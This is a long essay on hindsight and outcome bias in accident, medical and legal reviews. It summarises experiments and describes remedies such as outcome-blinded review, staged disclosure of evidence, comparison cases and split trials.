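This principle reflects a disagreement about what causes accidents. In what Dekker calls the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them, so the remedies include training, stricter procedures and discipline. He favours the new view, in which human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system.

Suppose a technician filed a safety notice instead of forwarding it. The help desk received 300 messages that day, the supplier had used the subject line "Release note 4.2", and technicians had been told to forward only messages marked urgent. Filing the notice made sense in those circumstances, and another technician would probably have done the same. On the old view, an investigator might write that the technician failed to forward the notice and recommend retraining, but retraining this technician would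 leave the next notice just as likely to go unforwarded.

To find such reasons, an investigator can go through the items in the order the person encountered them, writing down what the person was trying to do and what they could see at each point before turning to the next item. This order makes it harder to treat an early message as the first step towards an accident that nobody was yet expecting.

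Nearly everything people do makes sense to them at the time, so the principle can't by itself separate good decisions from bad ones. A surgeon who skips a safety check to get home early has a reason for skipping it. If an investigator treats having a reason as a defence, no decision can be judged bad, and an injured patient's family learns why the surgeon hurried but not whether that was acceptable.

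This objection holds for any review that stops once it has explained the decision. The remedy is to separate reconstruction from evaluation. Reconstruction establishes what the person knew, wanted and expected. Evaluation compares the person's conduct with the standard of care, the conduct expected of a competent practitioner in the same circumstances. Wittlin draws much the same distinction between finding out the circumstances and judging the conduct. A good explanation can even lead to a harsher verdict, as it would if emails showed that the officer had read the supplier's notice but kept to the date to protect a bonus.

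One person can finish the reconstruction before someone else begins the evaluation. The wording of the reconstruction shows whether it includes any evaluation. "The technician failed to forward the notice" contains a judgment, while "The technician filed the notice at 10:40 and did not forward it" leaves the judgment to the evaluator. An editor should be equally suspicious of "ignored" and "despite", which suggest blame, and "understandably", which suggests an excuse. If the hospital only wants to prevent another overdose, it may not need the evaluation, since it can change the forwarding rule without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

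### Evidence that reconstruction helps

The closest experimental test is a study of vision, *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012). The researchers showed students blurred photos, half of which contained a person. The photos slowly sharpened but never became fully clear. In the first experiment, 97 "performers" judged how likely each photo was to contain a person. Another 60 students, the "evaluators", saw the same blurred photos and estimated what share of the performers had reported a person. Of these evaluators, 20 had first seen the clear photo, 20 had first read whether it contained a person, and 20 had no such information. Everyone could earn up to $10 extra for accuracy.

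The evaluators' estimates should have depended only on what the performers had said. But among photos that drew similar answers from the performers, evaluators who had seen the clear version gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher if it showed a person than if it did not. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had read the statement and 8 for those with no information. Seeing the answer therefore had about twice the effect of reading it. If the same is true of accidents, a reviewer who has watched footage of an accident will find it harder to judge fairly than a reviewer who has read a sentence about it.

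Wu and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 31 new performers and 19 new evaluators. Among photos containing a person, those that the two groups looked at most differently had produced more hindsight bias than those they looked at most alike. This suggested that evaluators misjudged the performers partly because they knew where the person was and so looked at different parts of the photo.

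In the third experiment, 34 evaluators who had seen the clear photos did the first half of the task as before. In the second half, moving dots on each blurred photo showed them where earlier performers had looked. On photos containing a person, their average bias fell from 0.067 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. A control group of 37 went through both halves without dots, and its bias fell from 0.079 to 0.063. On photos without a person, the dots made no significant difference.

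According to the paper's abstract, the dots reduced hindsight bias, but bias fell by 0.035 with the dots and by 0.016 in the control group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = .20). The evidence that the dots improved accuracy is stronger. The evaluators' typical error, which counts misses in both directions, fell by 0.039 with the dots, significantly more than in the control group. Accuracy matters here because, as Wu and colleagues suggest, some of the controls may have guessed the experiment's purpose and shifted their answers to compensate. Such a shift may reduce a reviewer's average bias while still leaving them wrong about each case.

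Spotting a person in a blurred photo is very different from approving hospital software. Still, the biased estimates in the first experiment closely matched the pattern that Fischhoff and Beyth had found for remembered forecasts of President Nixon's trips, which is some reason to think that the results apply more widely. The dots also showed evaluators what people had attended to, which most files don't record. Logs of which pages someone opened, or a replay of their screen, are the closest substitute and the best evidence of whether someone noticed an item, so they are worth saving before an IT department deletes them.

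### How files and summaries mislead

A fuller file may also make hindsight bias worse, as longer descriptions did in Pennington's experiment. Gordon's explanation is that people can use each added detail to support the ending they know. But leaving the false alarms out of a decision-time file also misleads reviewers.

A partial solution may be for the case manager to include many documents but write almost nothing to connect them, giving reviewers a dated index instead of a narrative. This may help because, as Gordon notes, a written description is bound to be more coherent than what people learn by being involved. Whether it avoids the effect that Pennington found is a guess, since no one has tested it.

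Reviewers may still build the narrative themselves. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups with doctors in north-west England and north Wales. The doctors discussed a case adapted from a published homicide investigation without knowing how it had ended. Halfway through, the facilitators told each group one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone else, or had neither been harmed nor harmed anyone. The results are preliminary and come from only ten participants.

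After learning the outcome, the doctors still favoured the same treatment plans, but they saw the case differently and began to construct explanations for what had happened. Groups told of a homicide picked out parts of a letter about the risk to other people that they had paid less attention to before. Groups told that nothing bad had happened had a much higher opinion of the original plan than before. The doctors had the letter from the start, so having a complete file did not prevent the change.

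With so few people, the differences between the groups may be due more to who was in them than to the endings. The change within each group is more informative, although a second discussion of any letter might bring out new passages. The doctors may also have kept to their treatment plans partly because they had already defended them in front of colleagues, whereas reviewers who learn the ending first have no earlier opinion to defend.

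Many reviewers do not read the original documents and rely on a summary by someone who knows the outcome. In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) found hindsight bias in 40 real Wikipedia articles, taken as a group. They also ran three experiments in which a total of 720 people wrote or edited articles. The amount of bias in a text depended on how strongly the event made people want an explanation and on whether verifiable information about its causes was available. Giving writers content policies to follow had no detectable effect.

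These results suggest that accident reports are especially at risk of bias, since people want accidents explained and investigators look for verifiable causes. Meuer and colleagues name coverage of disasters and written expert opinions among the texts that might be particularly biased. An organisation should therefore not expect a house rule about neutral wording to make an investigator's report safe to put in a decision-time file.

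The bias can also spread from writers to readers. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written work, reports that more biased authors write more distorted texts, and that reading such a text can increase the reader's own bias. Meuer, von der Beck and colleagues (2021), in *What Drives Increases in Hindsight Impressions*, had people read short news items about an event and, a week later, a summary of it. Both repeated and new information strengthened the impression that the event had been foreseeable. Reviewers who have followed a case in the press for months may therefore be poor judges of it, even if every article was accurate.

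The timing of a correction for hindsight bias seems to matter. In *Debiasing Media Articles* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2021), 164 people wrote an article about a dam based on several newspaper reports. Some knew that the dam had later collapsed. Ten coders, who did not know which writers had received which information, rated how strongly each article hinted at the disaster. Techniques for reducing the bias made the articles hint less at the disaster when writers received them before starting, but had no effect when writers received them afterwards, with a prompt to revise.

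Editing a finished summary may be too late to remove the hindsight, so it is better to instruct the writer at the start to leave it out, or to give the job to someone who does not know the outcome. An organisation can also test the summary by showing it to a few outsiders and asking what they think happened next. If most of them guess the accident, either the danger was plain from the original documents or the writer has given the outcome away. Showing those documents to a second group of outsiders would help to tell which.

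### Trying the file on people who do not know the case

Israeli military intelligence reportedly uses a similar test in training its officers. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel's army by attacking on Yom Kippur. Many Israelis have since blamed the intelligence service for dismissing information that in hindsight seemed enough to show an attack was coming. In the exercise, cadets receive items much like those available before the war, changed just enough to disguise their source, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. They fail to predict it year after year, even though the lessons of 1973 are part of officers' training.

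The only account we found of this exercise is second-hand. Gordon heard about it from colleagues who had served in the Israeli Intelligence Corps, and gives no figures for how many cadets took part or what probabilities they estimated. The account is therefore poor evidence that the war was unforeseeable. The test's design is still worth copying, because it lets reviewers count how many people see something instead of arguing about whether it was obvious.

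A case manager could take a file containing only what was known when the decision was made, change the names and places, and give it to people with the same kind of expertise as the decider. These participants would estimate the probability of several outcomes and say what they would do. The set of cases should include some that ended well, also disguised, or participants will learn to always predict a disaster. Famous cases are hard to disguise, and changing too many details may remove facts on which the decision depended.

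Even a small group can refute a claim that the danger was obvious. If 20 qualified people read the hospital's file and none of them foresees a serious dosing error, probably fewer than 14% of such people would foresee one. (If 14% would, the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.) If 15 of the 20 foresee it, the case against the officer is much stronger.

The decider may still be at fault even if the group misses the danger. Participants can judge only what is in the file, so the test cannot show whether the decider should have asked for more. They may also share the decider's mistakes. According to the usual account of 1973, Israeli analysts were committed to the assumption that Egypt would not attack while its air force remained inferior to Israel's. If the cadets had learned a similar assumption from their instructors, their failure to see the danger would show that the error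 was common, but not that it was reasonable. Participants from outside the organisation are less likely to have learned its assumptions.

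## Hiding the outcome from reviewers in medicine

A file limited to what was known at the time of the decision does little good if the reviewer already knows that the patient died. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality*, asked 93 clinicians to score the care in three short written cases, as if for a hospital review meeting. The care was identical in every version of a case, but clinicians were randomly assigned to read that the patient had either recovered fully or died shortly after discharge. On a five-point scale, they scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and as poor if the patient died the next day. For a patient with a headache, the scores fell from adequate to poor. Scores for a patient with chest pain showed no such difference. Senior doctors were as susceptible to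 the bias as junior ones.

The title calls this hindsight bias, but the clinicians were grading care rather than estimating risks, so the error was mainly outcome bias. British hospitals have a legal duty to be candid with families, and Banham-Hall and Stevens predict that biased reviews will lead hospitals to wrongly tell families that an error killed a patient.

The study was small. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, on the blog St Emlyn's, adds that the participants apparently came from a single institution and that the order of the cases was not random. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that included a foresight group. Its participants were 191 doctors in the Netherlands, mostly emergency physicians. Each doctor read four cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor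 care, and each case was randomly given a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The doctors graded the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, so the experiment measured both outcome bias and hindsight bias.

| Case (intended quality of care) | Told of good ending: rated care adequate | Told no ending | Told of bad ending | Told of good ending: estimated risk of bad outcome | Told no ending | Told of bad ending |
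|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% | 38% | 49% | 62% |

In the fourth case, a headache patient who received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to either judgment. In the abdominal case, doctors who were not told the outcome graded the care much like those told it was good, so learning of a bad outcome lowered the grades. In the chest-pain case, learning of a good outcome raised the grades. Only 8% of doctors who were not told the outcome thought the care adequate, about the same as those told it was bad, compared with 24% of those told it was good. Hiding the outcome can therefore protect competent doctors from unfair blame and stop poor care from passing unnoticed because the patient was lucky.

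Only one of the 191 had experience of a medical disciplinary committee, so the figures are little evidence of how experienced reviewers judge. The cases were also brief, so some inference from the outcome may have been reasonable.

### How to run an outcome-blinded review

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 9 p.m. with abdominal pain. A doctor examines her, orders blood tests and sends her home at 1:30 a.m. Two days later, surgeons at another hospital remove her burst appendix, and she spends a week in intensive care.

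The case manager first removes everything written after 01:30, including the surgeons' notes and the family's complaint. The case manager also removes revealing labels from the file, because a folder name like "Serious incident 114" would let reviewers guess most of the hidden information.

Next, the case manager adds comparison cases, such as other patients who came in with abdominal pain that month. Most should be patients who recovered uneventfully, as most such patients do. At least one case should have a clear answer, to check that the reviewers are paying attention and know their job.

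Reviewers then get the question the original doctor faced and the information that doctor had. "What would you do next?" is a better question than "Was it safe to send this patient home?", which points to the decision that went wrong. A radiologist should see the original request form ("fall from height, any injury?") rather than a question about a particular bone. Reviewers should preferably come from another hospital, where they are less likely to have heard about the case, and should spend about as long on it as they would at work.

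They write down their judgment, their reasons and how confident they are. The case manager locks these answers before the reviewers learn anything more. The staged disclosure for the woman with abdominal pain might go as follows.

| What reviewers receive | What they record before seeing more |
|---|---|
| The notes and results up to 01:15, without the doctor's conclusion | What they would do next, and the chance that she is seriously ill |
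| The doctor's decision and reasons | A grade for the decision, with their confidence in it |
| A blood result that reached the department at 02:10 | Whether someone should have telephoned her |
| The burst appendix and the surgeons' findings | Any fact in the file that these findings put in doubt, and any change to an earlier answer, with the reason |

The blood result has its own row because it bears only on a later decision, whether to telephone her.

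The last row answers Wittlin's objection that outcomes can be evidence. If the doctor recorded a soft abdomen but the surgeons find signs that the appendix had burst well before the examination, reviewers may reasonably doubt the doctor's note. They may then correct their account of what happened and regrade the decision on that basis.

### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed staged disclosure further than hospitals have, because of a similar problem. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory changed its procedure at least partly because investigators had found circular reasoning in the case. An examiner who studies a suspect's clear print can start to see its features in the blurred print from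 the crime scene, and then count those features as a match. Similarly, a medical reviewer who knows that the patient had appendicitis can read too much into a note about nausea.

*Context Management Toolbox*, a 2015 letter, proposed the remedy, linear sequential unmasking. Examiners first analyse the mark from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print, and record its features and how confident they are in their conclusions. They then see the suspect's print, but may revise the first analysis only within limits. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that they also document every change, so that a later reader can see what they thought before and after seeing the print.

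*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends linear sequential unmasking to expert decisions that involve no suspect's print. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) sets out the three LSU-E criteria for ordering information: experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist would examine the body before reading what the police think happened. In a hospital review, monitor traces and test results would come before the nurses' later recollections, and the outcome would come last.

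Some forensic services have built this separation into daily work. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch police process in which only the examiner who first assesses a fingerprint mark knows the context of the case. Colleagues who later work on the mark see little more than a case number, an identifier for the mark and the name of the unit that submitted it. They also don't examine marks from their own region. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a similar protocol for bloodstains, which a New Zealand agency drew up after consulting managers and staff to minimize disruption to their work.

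These examples show that the procedure is workable, but it is less clear whether it makes conclusions more accurate in real casework. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories apply the extended version. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, then invited laboratories to help test how effective it was.

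Writing down a first judgment doesn't prevent people from abandoning it. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether people with a single gunshot wound had died by suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy findings first and then background information about the dead person's circumstances, and others saw them in the reverse order. Participants changed their decision 45.4% of the time when the background information came second, compared with 16.3% when the autopsy findings came second.

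In one case, 22 of the participants who had seen only the autopsy called the death a homicide and 2 called it a suicide. After they read background pointing to suicide, 28 called it a suicide and 3 a homicide. Participants who read the same information in the reverse order ended up split 13 to 11. Background on a person's state of mind is proper evidence of suicide, so many of these changes may have been justified. But the final answers depended heavily on which information came last.

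A medical review that reveals the outcome last and then asks for a final grade may therefore give the outcome more influence. The grade that counts should be the one reviewers locked before they learned the outcome. They should record any later changes in a separate column and support each with a new fact.

### Thirty-one radiologists and a scan from a lawsuit

The best-known test of outcome-blinded review in medicine concerned a CT scan of a patient with major trauma. The scan had led to a lawsuit, which the parties settled. Four radiologists who appeared as experts for the plaintiff had reported three findings that the original radiologist did not mention: fractures of the third and tenth thoracic vertebrae, and a 1 mm widening of the facet joints, which link the vertebrae, at the tenth. The case rested on the widened joints, because the experts inferred from them that the spine was unstable.

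Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, sent this scan and five other scans to 31 outside radiologists. One of the five came from another trauma patient with a similar history and similar injuries, three came from randomly selected emergency patients, and one was a control. The mix was meant to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload. The radiologists had eight years' experience on average and received $100 each, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the study. Nobody told them that any of the scans had been in a lawsuit. Semelka told the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, that they believed the study was about the performance of individual radiologists.

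| Finding | Readers who reported it, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Litigated scan: widened facet joints at the tenth thoracic vertebra (the basis of the lawsuit) | 0 |
| Litigated scan: fracture of the third thoracic vertebra | 0 |
| Litigated scan: fracture of the tenth thoracic vertebra | 19 |
| Matched trauma scan: all findings | 30 |

The matched scan rules out the simplest explanation for the zeros, that the readers were careless or not very good. The readers also thought someone was assessing them, which would probably have made them more thorough than usual.

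None of the 31 radiologists reported the widened joints, which is strong evidence on the narrow question of whether radiologists like these would have done so. Probably fewer than 9% would have, because at 9% the chance that none of the 31 would report the widening is about 5% (0.91³¹). The original radiologist did what nearly all of them would have done, so it is hard to sustain the claim that any competent radiologist would have reported it.

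The study can't show that the joints were normal. Four people who spent hours on a single scan may have seen something real that 31 people with a normal workload missed. It also can't show that knowing the outcome caused the disagreement, because the expert witnesses differed from the readers in several other ways. One side was paying them, and its lawyers would have had little reason to use a radiologist who saw nothing wrong. To isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, the researchers would have needed another group of readers who saw the same six scans and knew what had happened to the patient.

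The fracture of the tenth vertebra is harder to judge. Of the 31 readers, 19 reported it, so the true share of such radiologists who would report it could be from about 44% to 76%. Most colleagues would probably have caught the fracture that the original radiologist missed, but a large minority would have missed it too. A count of readers can't settle whether missing it falls below the standard of care.

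Hiding the outcome also does nothing to correct a bad habit shared by a whole profession. In another part of Plaum and colleagues' experiment, doctors ordered an ultrasound to look for appendicitis in 94% of patients without a functional disorder (such as irritable bowel syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome), but in only 75% of otherwise identical patients with a history of one. A blinded panel of such doctors might well excuse a colleague who had sent a patient with a functional disorder home without a scan.

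Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often speaks on malpractice, told AuntMinnie that it did not seem logical for four experts to see abnormalities that none of 31 reviewers saw. He called the proposal to replace expert witnesses with blinded panels "impractical and naive", since American juries hear one expert from each side. Semelka expected lawyers to resist the proposal because they are used to having an expert they control. The readers' fees came to $3,100, which is little for a lawsuit, but only 10 of the 31 thought $100 would be enough for a court-ordered reading. Blinded review would be easier to introduce in hospitals than in courts, because hospitals can change their own review procedures without asking a judge.

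Semelka and colleagues described their results as pilot data. One lawsuit can't show how often experts report findings that blinded colleagues would not. A researcher who picks a case because the expert testimony looks doubtful can expect blinded readers to disagree with it. Estimating the frequency would take a random sample of lawsuits, with several blinded readers for each.

### Telling radiologists where to look

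Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, tested more directly how information about an outcome affects radiologists. Twelve board-certified radiologists looked for tumours in 40 chest images, half of them abnormal. On the first reading, they knew only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again, without knowing that they were the same. This time the researchers told them that every image had originally been reported as normal and that every patient had been found to have a lung tumour six months later. They also told them which lobe of the lung the tumour was in.

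On the second reading, the radiologists marked 45% of the abnormalities in the right place, compared with 35% on the first. Most of the improvement was in the faintest abnormalities. They also marked more things that were not there, but only in the lobe they had been told about. On the 20 normal images, the average radiologist wrongly marked that lobe 4.2 times on the first reading and 7.8 times on the second. Outside the named lobe, false marks fell by more than two-thirds. The radiologists were no better at telling which images were abnormal. They had moved their attention to the named lobe, much as Wu and colleagues' evaluators looked in different places once they knew where the person in the photo was.

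An expert witness who knows a tumour was found later may be right that the earlier image shows it, and the plaintiff's lawyer can have other radiologists confirm this. But that does not show that a radiologist who knew only that the patient had a cough should have found the tumour.

Some of the change in the experiment may come from seeing the images again, because every radiologist did the readings in the same order and no group read the images twice without being told the outcome. The second instruction also gave both the outcome and the cancer's location. Radiologists who knew only that the patient later had cancer might have changed their readings less.

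### Whether the expert knows who is paying

Semelka's readers did not know about the lawsuit, so they also did not know which side had an interest in their answers. In party-blinded review, an intermediary chooses an expert and passes on the file without revealing whether the patient or the hospital asked for the opinion, but the expert may still read that the patient can no longer walk. Party-blinding therefore protects against loyalty to whoever pays, but not against outcome bias or hindsight bias. Conversely, hiding the outcome from an expert who works for the hospital protects against those two biases but not against loyalty to the hospital.

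Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. Jurors found an expert more credible if they heard that the expert was party-blinded, meaning the expert had formed an opinion without knowing which side wanted it. Such an expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side the testimony favoured. The study shows that party-blinded experts are more persuasive to jurors, but it could not test whether they judge cases better, because the experimenters had decided in advance what each expert would say.

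The extra credibility could even be a danger, because a lawyer might commission five party-blinded opinions and show the jury only the one that helps their case. The intermediary can prevent this by recording every opinion requested and disclosing them all.

### What comparison cases change

A Swedish study of breast screening shows how much it matters to mix the cases under review with ordinary ones. It looked at interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. Screening programmes review the earlier X-rays to see whether these cancers were already visible. McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, summarises the study, in which Moberg and colleagues tested two ways of reviewing the same 59 cancers. In one, they mixed the earlier X-rays with 416 others, nearly all from women without cancer. In the other,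 reviewers saw only X-rays from women who had later developed cancer.

With the mixed films, the three reviewers classed 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers as missed at screening, which is seven to nine apparent errors among the 59 women. Without the other films, they classed 27%, 27% and 25% as missed, or about 15 or 16 women. Knowing that every woman had gone on to have cancer was enough to raise the rate, even though the reviewers had not seen the later films with the visible tumours.

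Even the mixed review was probably too hard on the original radiologists, because about one film in eight came from a woman with an interval cancer. At an ordinary screening session, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Matching that rate would have taken thousands of films, so any practical review has to include a higher proportion of cancers.

The study also shows why reviewers should say exactly what they have seen. In the mixed review, two of the three reviewers picked out almost as many of the cancers by pointing to the wrong place, where no tumour later appeared, as by pointing to the right one. An audit that counted only recalls would have treated these lucky guesses as proof that the first radiologist had missed something.

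*A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* describes a Dutch programme in which radiologists from two units reread the earlier X-rays of 92 women with interval cancers, mixed in with their normal screening films. Both units picked up the same 15% of the cancers, and only one unit picked up another 21%. In a separate review, radiologists who knew about the cancers classed 25% as screening errors. Blinded readers had called back about three-quarters of those at least once. For the remaining women, roughly six, the informed reviewers saw an error where neither blinded reader had seen a reason for concern.

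The blind rereading seems to have affected the radiologists' daily screening. During the study and afterwards, they called back significantly more women, and significantly more of these were false alarms. Perhaps they had become wary of missing a planted case, though it is hard to be sure without a comparison programme. A false alarm means further tests and days of worry for a healthy woman. Hospitals that mix old cases into live work should watch for a rise in false alarms, or put the old cases in a separate session.

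### How the outcome leaks

The request for a review is often enough to give the outcome away. If a hospital reviews only cases that ended badly, its reviewers will know the outcome even if it is withheld. Semelka's team avoided this by not telling readers the real purpose of the study, but a hospital could do that only once or twice before everyone knew. A hospital could more easily keep telling reviewers that some of the cases went wrong and most did not, as long as it included enough uneventful cases to make this true.

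Someone who knows the outcome can also bias the file more subtly, through the details they stress when preparing it. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) describe this problem in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*. In some medical trials, committees judge what happened to patients without knowing which treatment they had. Blinding the committee is not enough if a researcher who knows the treatment writes its summaries, because that researcher may overstate some details and understate others. Similarly, a case manager who knows about the burst appendix could give a full paragraph to the nausea and half a line to the normal temperature.

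Besides using original documents instead of summaries, the case manager can give a clerk only a list of patient numbers and cut-off times. The clerk can then print each record up to its cut-off time without knowing which patients came to harm.

Even with a strict cut-off, a file can contain later information. Doctors sometimes write up an examination hours afterwards, when the patient is already worse. An electronic record may print today's list of past illnesses at the top of an old page, so that "appendix removed" appears above the notes from the night when nobody diagnosed the appendicitis. A file that stops abruptly may also make a reviewer suspect a bad outcome if the others end with a routine discharge letter, so the clerk should cut all the files at the equivalent point.

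The opposite mistake is to remove too much. A case manager might delete the doctor's instruction to come back if the pain got worse, because it seems to hint at the outcome. But the instruction was part of the care, and without it the decision to send the patient home looks worse than it was. Anything the doctor knew or did before the cut-off should stay in, even if it makes the outcome easy to guess. Some events can't be hidden. If a patient's heart stopped on the operating table, reviewers need to know that to judge the response.

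Asking reviewers to guess the outcome can expose a slanted summary. It can also test the blinding, if they guess after locking their grades and say what led them to it. If they say "her pulse was 130 and nobody repeated it", they are relying on a danger the doctor could also see, so the guess doesn't point to a fault in the blinding. But if they say "there was no discharge letter", the case manager has found a detail that leaked the outcome. Grades from reviewers who guessed because of a leak should not count as blinded.

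### Why images are easier than records

The most successful examples in medicine involve scans and X-rays, because the reviewer can see the same image as the original radiologist and answer the same question. The image doesn't change after it is taken, nobody has to summarize it, and the person under review did not create it. Kahan and colleagues make a similar point about trials, where photographs and video let an independent assessor judge what happened without relying on someone else's description.

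Unlike an image, a full medical record grows for as long as the patient stays in hospital, and several people write it, including some whose decisions are under review. It also leaves out much of what the doctor saw, such as how ill the patient looked, so reviewers who have only the notes may be missing much of the evidence as well as the outcome. Reading an image is one fairly contained judgment, while a week of hospital care involves dozens, and each needs its own cut-off for what the reviewer can see.

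Where blinding isn't possible, Kahan and colleagues suggest leaving less room for judgment. In a trial of blood transfusions, everyone in a hospital knew which policy its patients were receiving, and no one could prepare a blinded file. The researchers counted further bleeding only if a doctor had seen active bleeding during an internal examination, and ignored less definite signs such as how severe the vomiting of blood seemed. In a second trial, about fluid around the lungs, the patient's own doctor could order another drainage if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space. Below that level, the doctor had to agree on the decision with a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received. A hospital review could similarly let reviewers who know the outcome settle matters of fact, and send matters of judgment to a colleague who doesn't know it.

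### Blinding in hospital audits

Reviewing the quality of hospital care from case notes is compulsory in the United Kingdom, as Te (2022) notes in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*. Mortality reviews examine the care of patients who died, so reviewers know the outcome before they open the notes. To blind them, a hospital would have to add the notes of patients who survived. Adding two survivors for every death would triple the reading, which is probably the main practical obstacle.

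Unblinded review is still normal in research too. In *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* (2023), researchers who all worked or had worked at the hospital reviewed deaths on two surgical wards, and they listed hindsight bias among the study's limitations. Breast screening has had an alternative since the Stockholm study, but Hovda, Hoff and colleagues (2021), in *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening*, still used informed review for interval cancers in Norway's national programme. Informed review is useful for teaching, because radiologists can compare the early film with the later one and learn what a faint tumour looks like, but it is a poor way to estimate how many cancers a competent colleague would have caught.

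A Norwegian audit of births came closer to the full procedure. *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) looked at babies due to be born bottom or feet first. For each baby who died during birth or in the first four weeks, the researchers sought two who had survived, born at the same hospital, at about the same time and by the same method. Two obstetricians reviewed the hospital records knowing the outcomes, while two others, from different hospitals, did not know which babies had died.

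The blinded obstetricians had copies of the heart-rate traces and a detailed summary of each pregnancy and birth that omitted the newborn's condition. They judged whether the care had departed from national guidelines and whether it had been suboptimal. They also predicted whether the baby had died, as a check on whether the records revealed the outcome. One question was especially well designed because it lets reviewers judge whether a death was avoidable without learning that anyone died. For every birth, including those where the baby had lived, the obstetricians said whether a planned caesarean would have prevented a death if there had been one.

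Two features weakened the blinding. The author who wrote the summaries was one of the two obstetricians who knew the outcomes, the arrangement Kahan and colleagues warn against. All four reviewers then met and agreed on the final ratings, so the blinded pair discussed each case with colleagues who knew the outcome.

In their agreed ratings, the reviewers judged care suboptimal in 7 of 19 hospital births where the baby died (37%) and in 2 of 29 where it survived (7%). But when the four reviewers compared the same births with the guidelines in force at the time, they found no departures in either group. Care may have been worse in the births where the baby died, in ways the guidelines did not cover. In six of the seven deaths where they rated care suboptimal, the reviewers faulted the response to an abnormal heart rate, and a poor response can kill a baby. Knowing which babies had died may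 also have influenced the reviewers' overall judgment of care but not their stricter comparison with the guidelines. The agreed ratings can't separate these explanations, but the original ratings by the two blinded reviewers could help, since neither reviewer yet knew which babies had died.

A hospital that copies this design should therefore lock the blinded ratings before any meeting and publish them next to the agreed ones. None of the studies above randomly assigned real hospital reviews to blinded or ordinary reviewers and then followed what the hospital did with the results. A hospital could test whether blinding is worth the extra work by sending each file to one blinded panel and one ordinary panel, then comparing the faults they found and the changes they recommended.

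## Separate hearings and fixed standards in courts and inquiries

A court that may award damages must eventually hear about the injury, and anyone appointed to an inquiry into a war will know how it ended. Roese and Vohs note that the law of many nations allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, but knowing about the harm can still change a verdict.

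Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, describes an experiment about a precaution against flooding. The precaution cost $100,000 a year and would prevent any flood, and a flood would do $1 million of damage to a bakery, so the precaution was worth buying if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. Participants who had to decide in advance heard evidence about that chance, and 76% concluded that the precaution was unnecessary. Others heard the same evidence but also learned that nobody had taken the precaution and that a flood had happened. Of these, 57% found the failure to take it negligent.

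### Deciding about the conduct before hearing about the harm

A bifurcated trial has two stages. In the first, jurors hear what the defendant knew and did and what practitioners normally do in that position, and they decide whether the conduct met the standard of care. If it did, the case ends. Otherwise, they hear about the injury and decide whether the conduct caused it and how much the defendant should pay. In the flood case, the first stage would cover the river, the price of the precaution and the owner's decision not to buy it, but not the ruined bakery. Jurors would then be in nearly the same position as the participants who decided in advance, 76% of whom rejected the precaution.

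Legal scholars have proposed split trials for medical malpractice, police searches and disputed patents, but courts rarely hold them. Gordon, citing a 1992 review by Poythress, Wiener and Schumacher, reports that split trials favour defendants somewhat more than ordinary trials do, and that experiments suggest the same.

The court results are weak evidence on their own, because judges don't split trials at random. A judge has most reason to split a case when the claim of fault looks weak, because the first stage then looks likely to end the case. Suppose that 100 lawsuits include 40 weak ones, of which plaintiffs win 20%, and 60 strong ones, of which they win 70%, and that splitting a trial has no effect on the verdict. If judges split 30 of the weak cases and 10 of the strong ones, plaintiffs will win 13 of the 40 split trials (about 33%) and 37 of the 60 ordinary ones (about 62%), a difference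 due entirely to which cases the judges chose to split.

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning mock jurors to split or ordinary trials. But more verdicts for defendants in split trials would not prove that the split had removed hindsight bias. Jurors who haven't heard about the injuries also feel less sympathy for the plaintiff, and jurors who are unsure about fault can't compromise by finding the defendant liable but awarding little money. A foresight group would help separate these effects. If 24% of that group would have bought the flood precaution but only 10% of first-stage jurors find the owner negligent, the split may have made jurors too lenient.

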